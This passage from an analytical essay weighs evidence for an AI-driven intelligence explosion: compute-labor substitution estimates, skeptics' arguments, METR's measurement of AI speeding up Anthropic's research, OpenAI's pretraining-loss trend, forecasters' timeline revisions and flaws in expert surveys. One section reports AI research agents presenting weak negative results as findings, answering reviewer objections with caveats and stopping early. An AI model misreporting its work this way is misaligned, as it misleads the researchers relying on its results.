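The estimate of σ is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between compute and researchers from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, well above 1.

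But the experiments also got bigger, and what a company learned from a small model in 2016 might not apply to one thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which counts how many experiments a company can afford to run at close to the size of the largest models. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages. The estimate of σ dropped to −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labor can't replace experiments at all.

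So the same data imply that compute is no obstacle or that it is close to an absolute one, depending on what we count. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the figures for research compute are the least reliable. For lack of better ones, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They say that both estimates could be wrong if this ratio changed over time.

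Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many experiments on the same chips, K effectively doubles along with L. R then rises in proportion to S for any value of σ, and λ again only has to exceed β.

More efficient algorithms can make up for limited compute if small experiments remain informative. If researchers have to test ideas near full scale, however, efficiency gains don't increase the number of experiments a company can run, because the largest training run grows in effective scale too. Chan and colleagues consider the question open. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but nobody outside the companies knows how often this is good enough. Forecasters who rely on the compute objection and those who dismiss it are therefore both relying on a prior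 about how informative small experiments are.

### Past technologies and the wider economy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are skeptical for a different reason. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products that use those methods, and the adoption of those products, and they argue that separate factors limit how fast each stage can move. Their best-known precedent is the electrification of factories. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor did little for productivity, and the big gains came only decades later, after owners redesigned whole factories around electric power.

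The history of electrification is solid evidence about how slowly organizations change. It is weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because the loop of AI improving AI can run inside a single AI company. The company's researchers work on computers, can test many of their ideas quickly and don't have to persuade a hospital or a bank to change.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow that this loop might speed up the development of AI methods without limit. But they note that AI developers have long used AI in their work, and they expect its role to keep growing gradually rather than lead to a sudden takeoff. They also note that the number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years without an obvious rise in the number of new central ideas. The paper count is data, but the expectation that AI systems doing research would crowd around popular ideas, as human researchers do, is a prior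 drawn from the field's past.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a future in which much of this could be true alongside an explosion. AI might become extremely good at tasks where it can check its answers, such as improving algorithms, writing code and proving theorems, and improve much more slowly at everything else. Algorithms would then improve at an accelerating rate, with little effect on the economy. This wouldn't be AGI by the usual definitions, so even someone who is sure that the self-improvement loop will start soon shouldn't automatically expect AGI soon after.

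Erdil and Besiroglu come close to the opposite view. Their 2023 review of the arguments that AI automation would cause explosive economic growth (roughly ten times as fast as today's) describes a loop that runs through the whole economy. Today, doubling the number of machines doesn't double output, because there are only so many workers to use them. If AI could do the workers' jobs, a growing economy could build more workers as well as more machines. Doubling both would then at least double output, barring limits such as land and energy, and new ideas would raise it further. Because chips and factories multiply too, this loop can accelerate even if r for software is well below 1.

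In "Explosive Growth from AI Automation" (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. Even so, they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even. Their argument from increasing returns uses standard economics and has some support from long-run growth data. But it assumes that AI will be able to replace human labor almost everywhere, which past economic data cannot confirm.

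Two years later, according to the description of the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the same two men were convinced that the economy would one day double every year or two. They still didn't think an intelligence explosion was plausible, and their timelines ran to 2045 or later. So forecasters can expect AI to transform the economy but give no weight to the software loop, if they think progress depends on chips, data and experience of real work as much as on clever researchers.

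### Williams on responsible skepticism

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (November 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams tries to say how much skepticism is still reasonable. He challenges three connected beliefs that he calls the superintelligence perspective: that within a few years AI will automate most AI research and speed it up dramatically, that this will quickly produce systems far better than any human at nearly everything, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterward.

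Williams thinks that responsible skeptics can't dismiss today's systems as fancy autocomplete, declare that deep learning is about to hit a wall, or assume that human abilities have some mysterious basis that no machine could copy. They can still doubt the speed and scale of change, since self-improvement may be slower than enthusiasts expect, superintelligence patchier, and the effects on society more gradual.

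Williams's first reason for doubt is explicitly about priors. Crazy things rarely happen, and the superintelligence perspective predicts the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years. Thorstad starts from the same principle, but Williams draws a more modest conclusion. He finds none of the skeptical arguments he knows of decisive, so he thinks skeptics must allow that the enthusiasts might be right and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. The best skeptical arguments also give no reason to doubt the direction in which AI is heading.

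It seems right for a skeptic to combine a high q with a late F(t), as LeCun does. An intelligence explosion seems extraordinary largely because other technologies, such as drugs and crops, ran into diminishing returns. A skeptic who starts with a low prior for that reason should not lower it again because ideas get harder to find, since the evidence for that comes from the same history.

A hypothetical example can show how much a prior still matters after all the work on r. Two forecasters agree on the model and accept Tadepalli's estimate of r for efficiency, 1.07 with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Before seeing it, one of them had studied fields where progress had slowed and thought r was probably around 0.5, with an 8% chance that it was above 1. The other had studied computer chips and thought r was probably around 2, with a 92% chance that it was above 1. They were equally unsure, each allowing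 that r could be more than double or less than half their guess.

If both apply Bayes' rule, the skeptic's probability that r is above 1 rises from 8% to 21%, and the enthusiast's falls from 92% to 85%. Halving the uncertainty in the estimate but keeping its central value at 1.07 would move these probabilities only to 39% and 80%. The estimate is too close to 1 to give either of them much reason to switch sides.

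## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

Most of the data behind the estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all AI research themselves. AI now does a growing share of it, so it should be possible to check whether the research has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's rate of improvement is about twice what it used to be. METR's trials with individual programmers have found much smaller effects, and in the first trial, AI slowed the programmers down.

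### From code to capability

People arguing about whether AI is speeding up AI research may mean the share of code that AI writes, the time it saves on each task, the speed of research, or the growth in model capabilities. AI can write nearly all of a company's code and hardly change how fast its models improve, because the gain shrinks at each step between writing code and producing a more capable model.

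In a hypothetical lab, AI writes 90% of the code and makes coding ten times as fast. Researchers there used to spend 30% of their time coding. They spent the other 70% choosing questions, interpreting results and sitting in meetings, which AI doesn't speed up. A month's work now takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 months, so each researcher works about 1.37 times as fast.

Experiments also need computing power, and the lab has no more of it than before. If labor and compute matter equally, the pace of discovery rises only by a factor of the square root of 1.37, or 1.17. Suppose also that half of the growth in capability used to come from discoveries and half from larger training runs, which haven't sped up. Capability then grows 0.5 × 1.17 + 0.5 = 1.09 times as fast.

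| In the invented lab | |
|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | 90% |
| Time saved on a coding task | 90% |
| Speed of research | 1.17 times the old speed |
| Growth of capability | 1.09 times the old rate |

A 9% change would be hard to see in benchmark scores, and it would disappear if ideas got slightly harder to find in the meantime.

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argues from this figure that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled what each researcher gets done. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means that the other work isn't such a strict bottleneck.

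It could also mean that much of the extra code has little value. One reader of Kwa's post replied that his team now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

### Time saved on a task

People are bad at judging how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial on the question. Sixteen programmers chose 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task.

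The programmers took 19% longer when they used AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a 39% cut, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

This result is out of date as a measure of how much AI speeds up programming. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they worked on large, mature projects with strict standards, where AI helps people who already know the code less. The result is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed-up, which make up much of the later evidence.

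METR began a follow-up trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). The returning programmers were 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new programmers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

METR doesn't trust these numbers, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Programmers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

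All this probably hides the tasks and people that gain most from AI, so METR thinks the real speed-up is larger than it measured, but calls its data very weak evidence of the speed-up's size. The problem will get worse as AI improves, because this kind of trial needs people willing to work without AI.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked three different questions about how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would once have taken a week. This saves many hours of work, but it adds little to the research if nobody much needed the dashboard.

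Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may well have been more likely to respond.

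### Agents that do the research themselves

If AI could run a whole research project, the speed of human researchers would matter much less. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether it could, using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 to spend on AI and further credits for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

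The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started in sensible directions, often close to what the authors had done. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and then presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never changed course afterwards.

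The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents stopped with hours left and less than half of their $3,000 budget spent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in much the same ways.

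Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's writing. They had also spent months on their own answer to the same question and might prefer it. Kapoor and his fellow researcher Arvind Narayanan are the two skeptics who expect AI to be a "normal technology", but they have published much of the material so that others can judge it.

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could accept the results from Kirgis and colleagues without changing her mind much. She would point out that AI already does the engineering, which used to take up much of a researcher's time, and that people can supply the judgment until AI gets better at it, which might happen in the next model or two. Someone who doubts an explosion would reply that the hard part of research is deciding what to try and when to give up. He expects AI to learn this slowly because no computer can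 check such decisions quickly.

Her view would be less plausible if the best models at the end of 2027 did the engineering ten times faster and the original authors still rejected the models' papers for the same reasons. His would be less plausible if the researchers behind twenty unpublished papers graded AI and human work without knowing which was which and accepted both equally often.

### The estimate of a doubling at Anthropic

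METR assessed how fast the capability of Anthropic's models is growing, which is what matters most to a forecast. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, until the end of October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

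METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. METR's overall estimate was about 2, and it said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

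METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors mattered more when it began in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

Readers can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for crediting AI. Anthropic said that this evidence could help other developers. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, so a forecaster who thinks that AGI depends mostly on messier work could accept it and barely change her timeline.

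AI capabilities have accelerated before without AI doing much of the research. A new method can cause a one-time speedup without starting a feedback loop in which AI accelerates AI research. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of capability started rising faster at about the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth, which allows models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, didn't speed up.

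Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that Anthropic's public models alone could fit one big jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress before or after it. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. He revised his own forecast only slightly because he had expected something like this, and he was surprised that so many people hadn't. Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

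If AI has doubled the rate at which capability grows, it must have sped up researchers by far more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward through the steps that shrank the gain in the invented lab. Let f be the fraction of capability growth that used to come from better algorithms, with the rest coming from training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve 1 + 1/f times as fast as before to double total growth. That is 3 times as fast if f is one half and 2.5 times if f is two thirds.

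Discoveries also need compute for experiments. If compute matters as much as labor, the speed-up in labor has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for algorithmic progress, which gives 4 to 9 for labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the labor estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12, though the programmers in METR's first trial were also sure, wrongly, that they were working faster.

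Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since given a reason to prefer the lower end of her range. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he says that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders have usually overestimated their training compute. If "dominated" means that f is 0.8, algorithms only have to improve 2.25 times as fast, and 2.25 squared is about 5.

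If f were that high, a given research speed-up would also raise capability more than it does in the hypothetical lab. But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so on his account a shortage of chips for experiments could still hold back an explosion.

### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different measure of its progress, called pretraining loss. It measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, before developers train it further to answer questions or write software. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that better prediction underlies most progress in AI and that companies should use pretraining loss to set shared safety limits. He also thinks it conceivable that AI will bring many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as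 2027.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on code from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute should reduce the loss by less than the one before, so one would expect the decline to slow.

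Loss is a logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between for the next piece of text. If it is a natural logarithm, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%. Nobody knows exactly how much this improves useful abilities, so capability isn't necessarily growing seven times as fast.

The measure also leaves out the later stages of training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares reasoning models with published weights. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier (confidence interval 35% to 75%). So about half of the progress in those models isn't reflected in the loss, though it isn't clear that the same is true at OpenAI.

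Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would say that the trend line steepened just when AI became good at AI research, and that METR found an acceleration at Anthropic in the same year. They would expect the line to steepen again as better models contribute to the research.

The line bends at Spud, an OpenAI model from about March 2026, and the doubter could adopt the explanation that gw, a LessWrong user, gives in *gw's Shortform* (2026). Greg Brockman described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. It then fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and used computing power that it hadn't been able to use before. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat".

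That seems right to me for now, because the steep line covers less than a year and only a few models. But OpenAI can use up a backlog only once, so the doubter should give up this explanation if the loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year or more through 2027 without an unusual increase in compute. If the loss returns to falling by about 0.022 a year while AI does more and more of OpenAI's research, the person who expects an explosion should be much less confident.

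But a steady 0.156 wouldn't prove her right. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which progress can be fast without amplifying itself, for example because researchers are very productive. Progress can also start to amplify itself before anyone sees it speed up. To show that progress is amplifying itself, researchers would need to measure how much each generation of AI improves the next and whether that contribution is growing.

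### From a speed-up to a date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's estimate to move its forecasts much earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) mainly forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. It also forecasts when AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks, a higher bar than AGI.

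Suppose forecasters think that the Superhuman AI Researcher is six years away at the old pace of research. If the pace has doubled, it is three years away. But AI that can double the pace must already be better at research than the forecasters had assumed, so perhaps only four years' worth of progress remains, which would take two years at the new pace. If AI keeps getting better at research, the pace will rise again and the wait will be shorter than two years.

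Lifland and colleagues conclude from METR's estimates that AI itself is making progress 1.7 times as fast. (METR's measured rate was 1.9 times the old one, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.) Their forecasting model generates many possible futures from different assumptions. They discard the futures in which AI's contribution in November 2026 doesn't match METR's estimate, then see when the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in the rest. This is Bayes' rule by elimination, the same procedure that lowered Boris's q when 2050 passed without AGI.

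They also tried several simpler methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the futures that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
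| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson that assumes a software explosion | some time in 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | mid-2028 |

The first result moves later if the futures must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Weighing everything, all the forecasters think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

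The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them rely on the same year of data from the same company. If METR is wrong about Anthropic, several of these dates are also wrong.

It is also unclear how far one measurement should move them. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. A 4% chance is odds of 1 to 24, so evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 24 to bring it to even odds. METR's estimate might be that strong for someone who has seen the redacted evidence. For everyone else it seems weaker, because the estimate could easily be 1.3 or 3 and is multiplied by a guess of 80%. If the ratio were 10, the chance would rise only to about 29%.

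In fairness to Lifland and colleagues, the 4% came from a model they had reason not to trust completely. They looked for the flaw that had made METR's estimate so unlikely under the model but reached no firm conclusion.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a single year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. Their forecasts have since moved both earlier and later.

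By the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the "Automated Coder" had moved to late 2029. This milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Some of the apparent delay comes from comparing a most likely year with a median. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the speed in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the rapid advance to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay it further.

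The forecasts then started to move earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In July they raised the earlier 65% figure to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened their timelines slightly and changed their method. They had been extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI can finish, but nobody knew what length would mean full automation, so they began to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

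At that time Kokotajlo, who expected the Superhuman AI Researcher soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Three months later the whole group thought 2027 was likely. The forecasters have revised in both directions, so they are at least responding to evidence. But their dates changed this much in three months mainly because of one report about one company, which shows how uncertain the earlier dates were.

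In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Both groups follow the same few companies, so a reader who has already accounted for METR's estimate has little reason to revise much further just because these groups did.

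## What expert surveys assume about feasibility

Small groups such as the AI Futures Project and Sentinel forecast AI regularly, while surveys collect forecasts from hundreds or thousands of AI researchers, most of whom have thought much less about the subject. Newspapers tend to report the median answer as the date when experts expect AGI, but it depends heavily on how the question is worded. Anyone who answers "By what year will machines match people?" with a year is assuming that machines will eventually do so.

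### "By what year?"

Müller and Bostrom ran the best-known early survey in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They thought people would associate the term AGI with a particular camp, so they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead and defined it as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Later surveys set a higher bar, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

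They told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Then they asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI exists. For each probability, respondents could choose a year between 2012 and 5000 or tick "never". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

The assumption that science will continue undisrupted can change a forecast a lot. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of avoiding all five of their derailments, which include war and regulation, at 38%. Someone who accepted that estimate and gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2040 without disruption might give it as little as a 19% chance (0.38 × 50%) in the real world. That person's forecast would be higher if they thought research could recover from a disruption in time.

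The "never" boxes give a rough measure of q, the chance that anyone ever builds HLMI, but only for a world where nothing disrupts science. Ticking "never" for 50% means that the probability of HLMI will never reach 50%, so q is below one half. Boris, whose q was 0.3, would have given a year for 10% and ticked "never" for the other two probabilities.

| "Never" ticked for | Respondents | Implied q |
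|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 (1.2%) | below 10% |
| 50% | 7 (4.1%) | below 50% |
| 90% | 28 (16.5%) | below 90% |

If all 170 respondents answered, more than four in five thought HLMI at least 90% likely to arrive eventually.

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. This hardly affects the median date for a 50% chance, but the median date for a 90% chance, 2075, covers only the 142 people who gave a year. If we count the 28 who answered "never" as later than any year, the median for all 170 becomes the year that about 60% of the 142 gave or preceded with an earlier answer, which may be well after 2075.

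The answers aren't entirely consistent. On an earlier question about which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 17.8% (about 30 people) ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only two people thought the chance of HLMI would never reach 10%. Most of the 30 must have meant something weaker than what they ticked, unless they skipped the question about dates.

A much larger share had said "never" at AI@50, a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop. The organizers asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 41% chose "never" and another 41% chose "more than 50 years".

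Researchers may have become more optimistic between 2006 and 2012, and the two surveys asked different people, but the wording probably explains much of the gap. "Every other aspect" of intelligence could include emotion or even consciousness, which HLMI doesn't require. The voters also had to choose one of five answers, so they couldn't express doubt by giving a low probability. On the same day, only 14% said that people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. So at least some of the voters who thought machines would never simulate all of human intelligence must have thought that people would one day understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate thought.

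### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The largest survey of this kind took place in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues in 2022. It uses the stricter definition of HLMI from an earlier survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which adapted Müller and Bostrom's definition. Participants again had to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science, and to consider whether HLMI would be feasible rather than whether anyone would adopt it.

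Grace and colleagues randomly assigned participants one of two question formats. Half estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI (fixed probabilities), and half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (fixed years). Both formats describe the same probability curve, so they should produce the same forecast. But the fixed-probability group put the 50% date 17 years away, in 2040, while the fixed-year group put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

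Fixed years may lead to later dates because fixed probabilities presuppose feasibility. A researcher who writes a number of years next to "90%" accepts that HLMI has at least a 90% chance of arriving eventually, and anyone who disagreed had to type "never" or "infinity" into a space meant for a number. With fixed years, a researcher can express that doubt by writing 5%. Another possible explanation is that the list of 10, 20 and 40 years suggests HLMI is decades away.

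Asking about fixed years doesn't measure q either. Boris doubted that anyone would ever build AGI, while Carla was nearly sure that someone would but expected it to take a long time. Both gave 18% for 2050. If they also gave the same figures for the other two years, their answers would be indistinguishable.

The method of combining forecasts then hides any doubt about feasibility that the answers did contain. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve often used for waiting times, to each participant's three answers, and then averaged the curves. The cumulative probability in a gamma distribution always climbs toward 100%. A participant might give HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 11% within 20 and 20% within 40, and privately think the chance will never pass 30%. The fitted curve would still reach 50% in a little over a century and continue toward 100%. The average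 therefore treats every participant as having a q of 1, whatever they believe.

Answers of "never" were counted as a date 100 million years away. This keeps those participants' doubts in the average for any period of interest, which is better than leaving them out. It also means a minority can greatly delay the date at which the average reaches a given probability. If three participants in ten give HLMI almost no chance for centuries, the average reaches 50% only when the other seven give it about a 71% chance.

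2047 is the year when the average of these curves crosses 50%. It isn't the date the typical researcher would give, and it doesn't show how many researchers think HLMI will never arrive.

### Every task but not every job

Grace and colleagues also asked some participants about the "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The participants put it about 70 years later than HLMI. But full automation should come at about the same time as HLMI or earlier, since jobs consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task can presumably do every job.

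| Year of survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The average forecasts for 2023 even put HLMI ahead of machines that could do the job of a surgeon or an AI researcher.

Grace and colleagues don't know the reason but suggest several. Participants may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without disruption. Participants also had to forecast when four occupations would be automated, and then name one that would be among the last to be automated, before they answered the question about full automation.

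The last suggestion seems the most promising to me. "Every task" is abstract, and a researcher may picture a list of tasks like translation and coding. Someone who has just thought about surgeons has a hard case in mind, and full automation can't happen until the hardest case is automated. Many participants thought of work like their own. The most common category for the last job to be automated was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and health care with 56.

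The difference in instructions could matter too, but it could explain most of the 69-year delay only if people thought major disruption was both very likely and very long-lasting.

Part of the gap may also come from the gamma curves. Participants who were asked about fixed years for full automation gave no probabilities beyond 2073, 50 years out. Their curves are extrapolated after that, and 2116 is 43 years past the last year they were asked about.

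A rough check suggests that the HLMI date reflects what researchers expect better than the full automation date does. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area of AI had progressed toward human level since they joined it, then extrapolated that rate. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. However, progress in separate areas may not produce a machine that can do everything.

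Whether experts were asked about "tasks" or "occupations" affected the average forecast more than anything that happened in AI between 2016 and 2023. A forecaster who quotes either date without the wording of its question leaves out most of what determined that date.

### Questions about an intelligence explosion

Survey questions about an intelligence explosion usually assume that high-level machine intelligence already exists. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely machines would then be to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years. Grace and colleagues asked similar questions about AI that is vastly better than humans at all professions and about a dramatic increase in the pace of global technological progress.

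| Median answer, if HLMI exists | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Machines greatly surpass every human in most professions (Müller and Bostrom) | 10% | 75% |
| AI is vastly better than humans at all professions (Grace and colleagues) | 10% | 60% |
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically (Grace and colleagues) | 20% | 80% |

The two-year figures are a better guide than the 30-year figures to whether experts expect an intelligence explosion. Steady progress could easily produce superhuman machines 30 years after HLMI without any feedback loop.

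Grace and colleagues also asked people how likely an argument about this feedback loop was to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this could make progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median answer in 2016, 2022 and 2023 was "about even chance" (41% to 60%).

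This answer is compatible with the 20% for two years, though it looks more favorable to an explosion. The period is longer, and people may call an argument broadly correct if it only shows that something *could* happen. The argument is also conditional on AI doing nearly all research, so researchers can accept it even if they think that will never be feasible.

To get an unconditional forecast, we multiply by q again. If Boris gave the median answer of 75% for superhuman machines within 30 years of HLMI, he would think the chance that this ever happens is 0.3 × 75%, or about 23%. Both surveys report the conditional figure, which readers can easily mistake for the unconditional one.

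### Who answers

Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups, and 31% replied. The response rate varied a great deal.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two Oxford conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI researchers | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 |
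| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 |

People from the AGI conferences were 20% of those invited and 42% of those who answered. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts. The overall median forecast was 2040, the same as the AGI group's and ten years earlier than the most-cited researchers'. The groups disagreed more about what would follow. The median probability given to superhuman machines within 30 years of HLMI was 90% in the AGI group and 50% among the most-cited researchers.

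Still, ten years is a modest difference for groups with such different backgrounds. In March 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni sent his own survey to 193 researchers whom the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had named as Fellows. Walsh thinks this survey is hard to compare with Müller and Bostrom's, but that the results look similar if we treat Etzioni's question as equivalent to their question about a 90% chance.

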